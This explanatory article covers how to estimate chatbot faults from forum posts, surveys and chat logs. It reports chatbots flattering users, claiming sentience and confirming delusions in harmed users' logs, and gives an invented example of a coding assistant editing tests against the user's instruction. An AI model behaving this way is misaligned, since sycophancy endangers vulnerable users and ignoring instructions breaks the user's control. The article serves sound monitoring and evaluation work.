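Testing an app is slower and less precise. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared seven Claude models through the website, using 25 prompts submitted by hand. The site gave no fixed version number, so the models could be identified only by their displayed names and the time of each test. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, and found that none disclose which dated version the chatbot uses. A tester can at least keep the same account and subscription, turn off memory, and record the model's menu label and the app version each time.

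The companies' terms may also discourage larger tests. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, while five others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have clauses about competing products that could also apply to benchmarking.

Claude Code is easier to test than a website because it has numbered releases. If an old release still works, a tester can run it beside the new one on the same day with the same model and tasks. Any change on Anthropic's servers should then affect both, so a consistent difference between them would suggest that the cause is in the program.

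## Estimating how common a behavior is from forum posts

A tester who reruns prompts learns only about those prompts. Forum posts draw on the millions of other conversations that people have with a chatbot in the same week, which cover a much wider range of use. But even someone who knew the total number of conversations would have to guess how common a behavior is, because most instances are never posted, and the share that are can change from week to week.

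### From an event to a visible post

A forum reader learns about an insult only if the chatbot insults a user, the user notices, the user posts about it, and the reader sees the post. The expected number of posts that readers see is therefore

$$\text{posts seen} = N \times r \times n \times p \times v,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $r$ is the share of them that contain the behavior, $n$ is the share of those cases that users notice, $p$ is the share of noticed cases that they post, and $v$ is the share of those posts that readers see. The table uses invented numbers.

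| | Ordinary week | Week after a popular post |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 100 million |
| Insults, at 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Insults that users notice | 2,000 (20%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Insults that they post | 40 (2%) | 60 (2%) |
| Posts that readers see | 20 (half) | 40 (two thirds) |

When a post about a chatbot insulting people becomes popular, the number of visible posts about insults can double from 20 one week to 40 the next, even if the chatbot insults people just as often. The popular post makes users more alert to insults, and readers vote similar posts up the page. If the developer also halved the rate of insults in the second week, readers would see 20 posts again and miss the improvement.

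The share of cases that users report also depends on the behavior. Nearly everyone would notice a model calling them a fraud, but many would miss an invented figure in a long spreadsheet, so ten posts about each could represent very different numbers of cases. Some posts also disappear before anyone counts them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues started with 849,603 posts from chatbot forums but had to drop about 181,000 (21%) that had been removed or deleted.

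To estimate the rate from the posts, a reader has to divide by three shares that nobody outside the company knows. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be off by a factor of $3^3 = 27$ in either direction. If the best estimate were one insult in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could then be anywhere from one in 270,000 to one in 370.

The formula also leaves out mistaken reports, such as those from users who forgot their own custom instructions. If one conversation in a million leads to a mistaken post, 100 million conversations produce 100 mistaken posts, compared with 40 genuine ones in the ordinary week.

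### Who posts

Posts on r/ChatGPT come from many users, not mostly from a few habitual complainers. Dai and colleagues found that 89,346 users wrote the 137,154 posts they studied, an average of about 1.5 each. The median user posted once, and only 32 posted more than 50 times. On a typical day, about half the posts came from people posting there for the first time.

Most posters write only once, which makes it less likely that a wave of complaints comes from the same few accounts, although some accounts may be automated. It also means that the forum doesn't show what most posters thought of ChatGPT before, or the occasions when nothing prompted them to write.

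The number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers, so the average subscriber must have posted less often as the forum grew. The number of cases of a fault could therefore be growing even if posts about it hold steady at 20 a month.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues expect the people on chatbot forums to be more technical than most users and quicker to adopt new products. A fault in Claude Code affects programmers, many of whom know where to complain, but a fault that mainly affected retired people asking about their medicines might produce very few posts.

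Specialized forums are even less representative. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum about romantic relationships with chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, that has more than 75,000 members. An update that changes ChatGPT's personality could upset much of that forum while most other users barely notice.

Asking forum members directly is not an easy way to estimate how common a behavior is. Lee and colleagues also advertised a survey on several forums, a Discord server and TikTok, and received 502 responses. After they removed spam and responses that failed attention checks, 80 remained, and a further quality check left 43. They say the results are not meant to generalize.

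### Complaints around model releases

Rahimzadeh and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used a language model to classify Reddit posts by their attitude to the chatbot they mentioned. Their dataset had 668,063 posts, but they classified only those that contained text and mentioned a single model. Of the classified posts, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

These figures don't mean that 38% of users were unhappy. The program also seems to have labeled too few posts neutral. In a check against human judgments of 150 posts, the reported error rates imply that the program labeled 51 negative and 34 positive, while the human annotators labeled 42 negative and 26 positive. The test sample had a different mix from the full collection, so these counts can't give an exact correction, but the true shares of negative and positive posts are probably both somewhat lower than reported.

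The same method is more useful for comparing the periods before and after a release. The two periods were the same length, for example 46 days each for OpenAI's models and 55 days each for Anthropic's. The table shows the changes in percentage points for five releases.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
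| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

Posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 points after Claude 4.1. At least part of this rise probably reflects a real fault, since server faults affected Opus 4.1 during that period, in August 2025.

The largest shift, which followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1, has a different explanation. The number of posts grew 19-fold, and many of the new complaints were about errors and downtime at a service that could not meet demand. Most people who posted after the release had not posted before it, so the shift doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

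Complaints can also rise without any fault in the model. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change in any theme in the study. Users were mainly asking why they could not yet use the voice and video features that OpenAI had demonstrated.

Attitudes shifted significantly around 17 of the 35 releases, while chance alone would produce about two such shifts. But the tests assume that posts are independent, and the researchers acknowledge that the same people post repeatedly and that discussion comes in bursts. Some of the 17 shifts may therefore be due to chance.

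The choice of forum also affects the estimate. On forums devoted to Claude, 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative, compared with 28.7% elsewhere, possibly because people go to a product's own forum when they need help. This eight-point difference is larger than the shift after Claude 4.1, so anyone who compared r/ClaudeAI in one month with a general forum in the next could mistake the difference between forums for a change over time.

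### Emotional engagement after the release of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it also withdrew GPT-4o, to which some users had become attached. In the following week r/ChatGPT had 4,898 posts, about five times the usual daily number. Dai and colleagues identified 1,332 of them as complaints of three kinds: frustration with a version of the product, anger about losing GPT-4o and the ability to choose a model, and conversations that had gone missing. At least 406 of these complaints, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement, such as using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship, or grieving over a lost chat.

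Yet an OpenAI study that Dai and colleagues cite found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Dai and colleagues regard the difference as some evidence of how strongly this use affects people. It shows that OpenAI could not have predicted from the share of messages alone who would be upset, but neither percentage measures harm.

The 30.5% is a share of complaints, so it depends on how many other complaints people posted. If a login failure had produced another 1,332 complaints that week, the share would have fallen to about 15% without any change in the number of emotional posts. People attached to GPT-4o also had an unusually strong reason to post, because it had been withdrawn. Complaining also isn't the same as being harmed, since an angry user may feel fine a week later and someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot may be delighted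 with it.

The 1.9% is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many users discussed such subjects. If everyone sent the same number of messages, it could come from 1.9% of users who discussed nothing else, or from 19% who sent a tenth of their messages about these subjects. It also doesn't measure how ChatGPT replied or what happened to the user afterwards. Measuring harm would require following a sample of users over time, including those who never complain, and comparing them with similar people who use the chatbot differently or not at all.

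### How much a burst of complaints should change a reader's mind

A burst of complaints is some evidence of a decline, even if it can't show how common the problem is. The evidence is stronger if such bursts are rare when nothing is wrong.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot really gets worse in 10% of months. A burst of complaints follows 80% of these declines, but 30% of ordinary months also bring one, perhaps because of a price rise or a popular post. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a decline after a burst as

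$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.08}{0.35} \approx 23\%.$$

Suppose a chatbot really declines in 10 out of 100 months, and 8 of those months have a burst of complaints. If 27 of the other 90 months also have a burst, only 8 of the 35 bursts (23%) reflect a real decline. A reader who sees a burst should therefore raise their estimate of a decline from 10% to 23%, but still think it more likely that the chatbot hasn't changed.

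Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every decline. If a burst followed every decline, the probability that a burst reflects a real decline would rise only from 23% to 27%. If bursts occurred in 5% of ordinary months instead of 30%, it would rise to 64%. One way to reduce false alarms is to count only posts that describe the same specific symptom, as many posts did during the GPT-4o wave of April 2025.

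A second burst on another forum would raise the probability from 23% to 44% if it were independent of the first, but would add very little if the people posting were reacting to the first forum. The absence of a burst lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%, but only for declines that users can notice.

The choice of numbers is the weakest part of the calculation. A reader could estimate the false-alarm rate by counting the bursts of posts in a forum's history that had no confirmed fault behind them. But that would overstate the rate if developers had missed some faults or never announced them.

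### What drug regulators have learned

Drug regulators have a similar problem because doctors and patients report only some side effects. *The Adverse Drug Reactions from Patient Reports in Social Media Project* quotes an estimate that, on average, no more than 5% of serious reactions get reported. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites French estimates for 1997 to 2002 that put the unreported share between 78% and 99%. At those rates, each report could stand for about 5 to 100 reactions.

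Regulators partly avoid the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the share for other drugs. If 30 of 1,000 reports about one drug mention a rash, compared with 100 of 10,000 for all others, the ratio is

$$\frac{30/1{,}000}{100/10{,}000} = 3.$$

A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure risk, because it can rise just from people no longer reporting the drug's other side effects. Researchers could apply the same calculation to forums, for example by comparing the share of complaints about Claude that mention forgetfulness with the share for other chatbots.

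The European project WEB-RADR, which ran from 2014 to 2017, tested whether social media could reveal drug side effects. *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) describes its main test, which covered 75 drugs and millions of Twitter and Facebook posts written between March 2012 and March 2015. Software picked out the drugs and symptoms mentioned in the posts. The researchers then applied the standard statistical methods and simple counts to both the posts and VigiBase, a database of official case reports.

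They checked the results against two sets of known problems: 200 safety signals that the project had validated and 62 drug label changes by the US Food and Drug Administration. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a real problem above a false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing would give.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validated signals | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
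| Accuracy on the label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Validated signals found early, at best | 31 of 200 | 66 of 200 |
| Label changes found early, at best | 4 of 62 | 17 of 62 |

Even the 31 early detections are weak evidence that monitoring social media works, because a method that raises alarms at random will sometimes raise one before the official date. Caster and colleagues advised against such monitoring if it would detract from other safety work.

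Their result may partly reflect poor software. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, criticizes WEB-RADR for identifying symptoms mainly by matching strings of text, a method it calls extremely basic even for the time. WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* gives this objection some support. It reports that adding the wording of past case reports to the software's dictionary doubled its sensitivity, the share of reactions it could recognize.

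Other studies have been more encouraging. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* reviews 14 studies, nine of which found signs of a problem between three months and nine years before official action. Eight of the nine used mainly specialized health forums or networks. However, finding early posts about a drug that regulators later withdrew is much easier than picking out that drug in advance. One example is a single post about heart valve damage, seven months before the withdrawal of the drug benfluorex. Judging such a result also requires knowing how many similar posts concerned drugs that turned out to be safe.

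Forums may be better at revealing unpleasant effects than dangerous ones. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared posts on AskaPatient with official US reports. For the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, the people posting were about ten years younger on average, and 2.5% of posts described serious pain, compared with 38.2% of official reports. WEB-RADR found that social media might be useful for a few subjects, including skin discomfort and elevated mood.

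### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Chatbot forums are in some ways easier to use than the posts that WEB-RADR searched. WEB-RADR's software had to identify which drug a person was taking and whether they were describing a side effect, whereas most posts on r/ClaudeAI are about Claude. People who take no medicine can have heart attacks, so one case is weak evidence that a drug caused it, but one genuine transcript is enough to show that a chatbot insulted someone. This advantage disappears when a post claims that a chatbot made someone depressed, because depression has many other causes.

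Prescription and vaccination records help regulators estimate how many people received a product. The US vaccine database, VAERS, also combines voluntary reports with ones that manufacturers and health professionals must submit. Outsiders who study chatbots have neither usage records nor mandatory reports. Unlike a vaccine, which normally keeps the same formula under the same name, a chatbot can change several times in a month, so posts from March and April may concern different products.

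### Comparing groups of users

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reporting systems have had limited impact when they handle complaints one at a time. VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, is instead used to find patterns across many reports. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find such patterns when most people who experience a problem never report it. Their framework is meant to identify groups that a system harms more often than average, and it doesn't estimate the total number of cases.

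The method needs to know what share of all users belongs to each group. It compares this with the group's share of reports, then allows for the possibility that some groups report more readily:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{share of reports} \div \text{share of users}}{\text{relative tendency to report}}.$$

A group's relative tendency to report is the number of reports it makes per actual harm, divided by the same figure for the whole population. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but files 35% of reports, which is 1.75 times its share of users. If its relative tendency to report is at most 1.25, its risk of harm is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times the average. The overall reporting rate cancels out, so this bound is the same whether people report one harm in ten or one in a thousand.

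To estimate how often a group actually experiences harm, the framework needs stronger assumptions. If $s$ is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, the rate of harm is

$$\frac{s-f}{t-f},$$

where $t$ is how often members report harms that happened and $f$ is how often they report when no harm happened, both as multiples of the average reporting rate across all users. With $s = 1.5$, $t = 2$ and $f = 1$, half the group has experienced the harm. If $t$ is 3 instead, the answer falls to a quarter. The reports themselves can't show which value is right.

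Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the framework on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used a test that remains valid even if they check it after every new report. One version, set to flag any group with more than twice its expected share of reports, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. However, the researchers already knew which illness to look for and had government figures on who had been vaccinated.

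They also simulated complaints about refused mortgages, using 2019 US records that let them check who had really been treated worse. In the three reporting patterns they tried, the strongest tendency to report in any group was 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times the average, so assuming a maximum of 1.25 would have been wrong in all three. In the least favorable pattern, applicants with the weakest finances complained most. With one combination of test and threshold, the first group flagged had an average true risk only 1.05 times that of the whole population, so the test had mostly detected a readiness to complain.

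The complaints about GPT-5 show how much an estimate of risk depends on users' tendency to report. Emotional engagement accounted for 30.5% of complaints and 1.9% of messages, a ratio of 16. That ratio would suggest four times the average risk if emotionally engaged users were four times as likely as average to post about a given harm, and no extra risk if they were 16 times as likely. The calculation also treats OpenAI's figure, a share of messages, as if it were a share of users.

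Developers could make such comparisons more reliable by publishing usage figures for each version of a product. Suppose one release of Claude Code accounted for 30% of users and 60% of complaints about forgetfulness. If those users were at most 1.5 times as likely as average to report a given fault, their risk of encountering forgetfulness would be at least $2/1.5 \approx 1.3$ times the average. Outsiders would also need to know which release each complaint was about, and users seldom mention this.

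## Monitoring a forum for slow changes

The way people use a chatbot can change over months without causing a burst of complaints. If posts about using ChatGPT for therapy rise from about one a day to three a day over two or three years, regular readers of a forum may not notice, because no single week looks unusual. Dai and colleagues developed PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) to detect such trends and tried it on the first three years of r/ChatGPT.

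### How PuLSE finds topics

PuLSE doesn't start from a list of keywords, so it can pick up subjects that nobody thought to search for. It has five steps:

1. An OpenAI program converts the title and text of each post into a long list of numbers. Posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they use different words.
2. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in these lists. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each post's numbers by combining a few patterns from a fixed set, which had 64 patterns in this trial. Because it can use only a few for each post, the most useful patterns are ones that many posts share.
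3. A language model reads examples of the posts that contain each pattern and gives it a name, such as "login problems". These named patterns are the topics.
4. Every day, one statistical test checks whether the topics still describe new posts. It measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds them. If there is strong evidence that the error has risen more than 5% above its original level, PuLSE sends an alert and learns a new set of topics from all the posts so far.
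5. A second test checks whether a topic that someone has chosen to track has grown.

The first set of topics came from posts up to March 23, 2023. Over the following two and a half years, the test in step 4 showed a need for new topics only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The changes were mostly unsurprising. For example, a topic about Google's Bard chatbot disappeared, and one about its successor, Gemini, replaced it.

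### Testing a topic every day

Suppose a topic made up 2% of posts before someone began tracking it. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption that a test looks for evidence against, is that the topic has not grown by more than 5%:

$$H_0:\ \text{expected share of new posts} \le 1.05 \times \text{average share of past posts}.$$

In this example the limit is 2.1%. The tolerance keeps PuLSE from sending alerts about trivial growth.

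Running an ordinary test every day would produce too many false alarms, as it would for a daily benchmark tracker. PuLSE instead keeps a running score for the topic, which starts at 1 and changes each day:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} \times \left[1 + \lambda\,(x - m)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the topic's share of that day's posts, $m$ is the limit, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that PuLSE sets using only earlier days. PuLSE sends an alert when the score passes 10.

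If a topic stays within its limit, its score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and never has the odds in their favor. The gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, because with a better chance they could stop there each time and come out ahead on average. So the chance that the topic's score ever passes 10 is also at most 10%, however long the test runs. Someone tracking several topics has to divide the 10% among them, which means each score has to pass 30 with three topics and 640 with all 64.

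Despite this guarantee, PuLSE may send an alert when nothing lasting has changed. For example, a popular post can set off weeks of imitations, which really do raise the topic's share in those weeks. An alert also doesn't show when the growth happened. The limit depends on the average of all past posts, so a topic that grew before tracking began can trigger an alert without growing further.

The test is also slow. Because $\lambda$ can't exceed 1, a topic one percentage point above its limit raises the score by at most 1% a day, so the score takes about 230 days to reach 10. For a topic three points above its limit, it takes at least 78 days. Users had the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 for about four days. A topic would have had to fill more than three quarters of all posts to trigger an alert in that time.

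### The rise of therapy and companionship posts

Besides testing PuLSE, Dai and colleagues analyzed all three years of posts at once, using 128 topics. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about companionship or attachment to a chatbot rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to rise around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

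The match with GPT-4o's release is only approximate. Dai and colleagues fitted straight lines to each topic's share and let them bend only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases. The releases before and after GPT-4o's were on January 10 and July 30, 2024, so the analysis would probably have placed a rise that began in April or June at GPT-4o's release. OpenAI also rolled out ChatGPT's memory that April, which could easily have made the chatbot seem more like a confidant. Dai and colleagues say they are not making formal causal claims.

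A fall in posts about other subjects, such as programming, can't explain much of this rise. If 7 of every 1,000 posts were about therapy and that number stayed the same, the total would have to fall to about 230 for therapy to reach 3%. The forum's volume varied a lot, but it didn't follow the trends in these topics.

More posts about therapy could mean that more people used ChatGPT for therapy, that they used it more often, or that they had become more willing to post about it. Even if use did increase, the model might not have caused it. Comparing r/ChatGPT with forums for rival chatbots would help check this. If therapy posts rose just as quickly on those forums in the summer of 2024, GPT-4o would be a poor explanation for the increase.

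The posts also do not show that anyone was harmed. One in five posts about therapy was also a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Fortune (2025) describes a viral Reddit post of this kind, whose author said ChatGPT had helped them more than 15 years of therapy, though Fortune could not confirm the person's identity. Among posts about companionship, only 4.9% were stories of positive impact, while 6.2% discussed whether AI was sentient and 6.6% complained of a recent decline in quality. Only 364 posts were about both topics, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, so a developer responding to one topic would have missed most of the posts about the other.

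### Whether the alert would have been early

Dai and colleagues report an alert date of October 29, 2024, for therapy posts, assuming that someone was tracking three topics. The table gives the alert dates for all five topics they list. A range means the date depends on when the test started.

| Topic | Tracked alone | One of three topics | One of 64 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on AI as a therapist or confidant | October 20, 2024 | October 29, 2024 | December 16–17, 2024 |
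| Gratitude toward ChatGPT | October 25–26, 2024 | November 12–13, 2024 | January 5–7, 2025 |
| Medical and psychological advice | November 29 – December 19, 2024 | January 10 – February 19, 2025 | May 17–30, 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | December 30, 2024 – February 1, 2025 | February 8–27, 2025 | April 16 – May 7, 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | March 5–8, 2025 | April 4–11, 2025 | May 28–29, 2025 |

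The researchers ran the trial after the event, so nobody received any of these alerts. They also picked the therapy topic by hand, when they already knew that emotional reliance on ChatGPT had become a serious concern. Someone choosing three topics in April 2024 might have picked privacy, cheating at school and jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its rules) instead.

The last column is a partial answer to this objection. Someone who tracked all 64 topics, without guessing which would matter, would still have received the therapy alert in mid-December. But they would probably have received many others too, and Dai and colleagues don't report how many. Growth alone would not have singled out therapy, because in the three-year analysis therapy posts grew fivefold, while posts about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) grew about eightfold and posts about data leaking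 between chats grew nearly sixfold.

The gratitude alert shows the same problem. It would have come within a few weeks of the therapy alert, and a reader in the autumn of 2024 would have had little reason to treat the therapy alert as a warning and the gratitude alert as good news. Both might have looked like good news, since so many therapy posts were grateful.

The date of the alert also depended on which topics the autoencoder had found. In the first set, the therapy topic never triggered an alert, even when tracked alone, apparently because it described later posts poorly. The closest topic in the second set, medical and psychological advice, would have triggered an alert at the end of November at the earliest. The topic behind the October alert appeared only when PuLSE learned its third set in April 2024, about a month before GPT-4o came out. If the forum's posts had changed a little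 more slowly that spring, PuLSE would have learned the new topics later, and the alert would probably have come later too.

The October 29 alert came after the press had begun covering AI therapy. In a footnote, Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post story on the subject from October 25, 2024, four days before the alert. They acknowledge that news outlets were discussing therapy as a growing use of chatbots in late 2024, though mostly through individual stories. OpenAI had also begun to look into the matter. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, from May 2024, inspired the company's first study of how the chatbot affected its users. OpenAI published a four-week experiment on emotional use in March 2025, but it is unclear when the experiment took place.

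PuLSE would therefore not have revealed an unknown use of ChatGPT, but it could have given outsiders a reason to read the posts and a dated measurement of the use's growth, which individual stories don't provide. A fair test of early detection would fix the topics and rules beforehand and count every alert, including false alarms. Dai and colleagues now run a website that adds new r/ChatGPT posts daily, so someone could carry out such a test.

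### From a Reddit thread to a newspaper count

In the spring of 2025, people on r/ChatGPT began describing relatives and partners who had developed delusions while using the chatbot. *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* (Tangermann) summarizes a Rolling Stone report from that May about their accounts. Some of the people they described believed they had a sacred mission on behalf of a sentient AI. "The messages were insane and just saying a bunch of spiritual jargon," one person said.

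Most of these accounts were second-hand. They were good evidence that several families were frightened and that their stories had something in common. But they generally lacked the complete conversations, so readers could not tell whether ChatGPT had introduced the delusions, agreed with them or merely been in use while they developed. Heavy use could also be a symptom of psychosis rather than its cause, since someone in the early stages may start using a chatbot for hours a day. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had raised the possibility of chatbot-related psychosis in 2023, well before the thread.

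OpenAI had also seen signs of the problem before the thread. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. PuLSE's spirituality topic would have triggered an alert that same month if someone had tracked it alone, or in early April if they had tracked it as one of three topics. Either alert would have come several weeks before the Rolling Stone report, but no earlier than the emails. The alert would also have been a vague warning, since posts about spirituality could have increased because people were discussing religion.

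Later accounts added less evidence than their number suggests. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, describes "multiple Reddit testimonies and a Rolling Stone feature". An AI wrote the summary, and the OECD warns that the summary does not represent the organization's official views. The thread, the article and the database entry rely largely on accounts from the same families.

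According to The Decoder, a New York Times investigation in November 2025 found nearly 50 new cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases are much stronger evidence of serious harm than posts about unnamed relatives. But they can't be used to calculate a rate, because the newspaper looked for people in crisis and could not know how many it had missed. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused it.

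### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that this would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

The estimate of 560,000 people covers anyone whose ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis, including people who were ill before they ever used a chatbot. It is therefore not a count of people ChatGPT made psychotic. To estimate how many cases ChatGPT caused or made worse, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without it.

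Some of the flagged users were probably not ill at all. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some harmless conversations. As an invented example, suppose 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If the system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, it flags

$$0.03\% \times 0.80 + 99.97\% \times 0.0005 \approx 0.07\%$$

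of users, and only about a third of those really show the signs. OpenAI did not publish its system's error rates, so outsiders can't make this correction with real numbers. It could also have missed people who didn't mention their symptoms, and the company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

The estimate also measures the condition of users, whereas the Reddit thread was about what the chatbot said to them. OpenAI said that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but did not say how common they had been. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% on more than 1,000 test conversations, but OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so those percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The clinicians who judged responses for the company agreed with one another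 only 71% to 77% of the time.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and their colleagues, came closer to measuring the chatbot's contribution. They used an automated system to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or a user's claim to a grand spiritual identity, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". The researchers mainly rated potential because a conversation seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

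Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in conversations that users had given feedback on. From late 2024 to late 2025, a growing share had at least moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to either model. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Even a developer with access to the conversations, if it studies only those that users chose to send, can have the same difficulty as someone watching r/ChatGPT in telling whether the model or its users changed.

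### What the chat logs added

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs, which the Reddit thread had lacked. The logs contained 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families had done so. Many of these people came through a support group, and some had already appeared in news reports. Journalists had confirmed some of the events described in the logs. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

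The researchers drew up 28 categories of message and had a Gemini model apply them. In the logs, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". So the chatbots themselves often supplied the flattery and talk of awakening that relatives had described on Reddit.

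The logs can't show how common such conversations are. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The table shows why the measurements aren't interchangeable.

| Source | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages with such signs | 0.01% |
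| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | Under 0.1% |
| Moore and colleagues | User messages showing delusional thinking, in the 19 selected logs | 15.5% |

The last figure is about 1,500 times OpenAI's figure for messages, but the two don't conflict, because the last figure covers only people who had already come to harm, while OpenAI's covers everyone.

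The study also shows roughly how often automatic labels are wrong. Two researchers read every message that the Gemini model had marked as a user's violent thoughts and confirmed 82 of 133 (62%). For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81 (85%). If a similar system were applied to ordinary conversations, where such thoughts are far rarer, a larger share of its flags would be wrong. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

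The logs don't establish cause either. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have written and received more of them. There was no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements, but describes this mechanism as provisional.

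Researchers have since turned such conversations into a repeatable test. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to check whether a chatbot shows the harmful behaviors that experts identified in such conversations. It found that current chatbots still do. A developer could run the test before releasing a model, without waiting for users to report problems on r/ChatGPT. The result would show how the model responds in conversations like those of the 18 people, but not how many of its users will have such conversations.

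## Reporting a fault so that the developer can act on it

An engineer who reads "it's useless now" on a forum can't tell which product the user means, what it did wrong or when the trouble began. Suppose the complaint comes from a programmer whose coding assistant has started ignoring an instruction not to edit the project's tests. The table shows how the programmer could turn the complaint into a report that an engineer can investigate. The product and numbers are invented.

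| Part of the report | What the programmer writes |
|---|---|
| Fault | I told the assistant not to edit the tests. I left the session for 90 minutes, and it edited them soon after I came back. |
| Conversation | Feedback identifier 7F3A-22 |
| Product and version | Desktop app 3.4 on a Mac, model menu set to "Standard" |
| Settings | High effort, memory off, no custom instructions |
| Date | First seen on May 12, about 3 p.m. Berlin time |
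| Attempts | It edited the tests in 7 of 10 new sessions with a 90-minute break, and in 0 of 10 without one. |
| Comparison | On May 13 I ran 10 sessions with a break in version 3.3, which I used until last week. It edited the tests in none. |

The ten sessions without a break make this a much better report. On the new version, the assistant edited the tests in 7 of 20 sessions. If the break made no difference, the chance that all seven would fall in the same group of ten is

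$$\frac{2\binom{10}{7}}{\binom{20}{7}} = \frac{240}{77{,}520} \approx 0.003.$$

An engineer can therefore start by checking what the program does when someone returns to an idle session and what changed after version 3.3. The programmer reporting the fault doesn't need to offer a theory about the cause.

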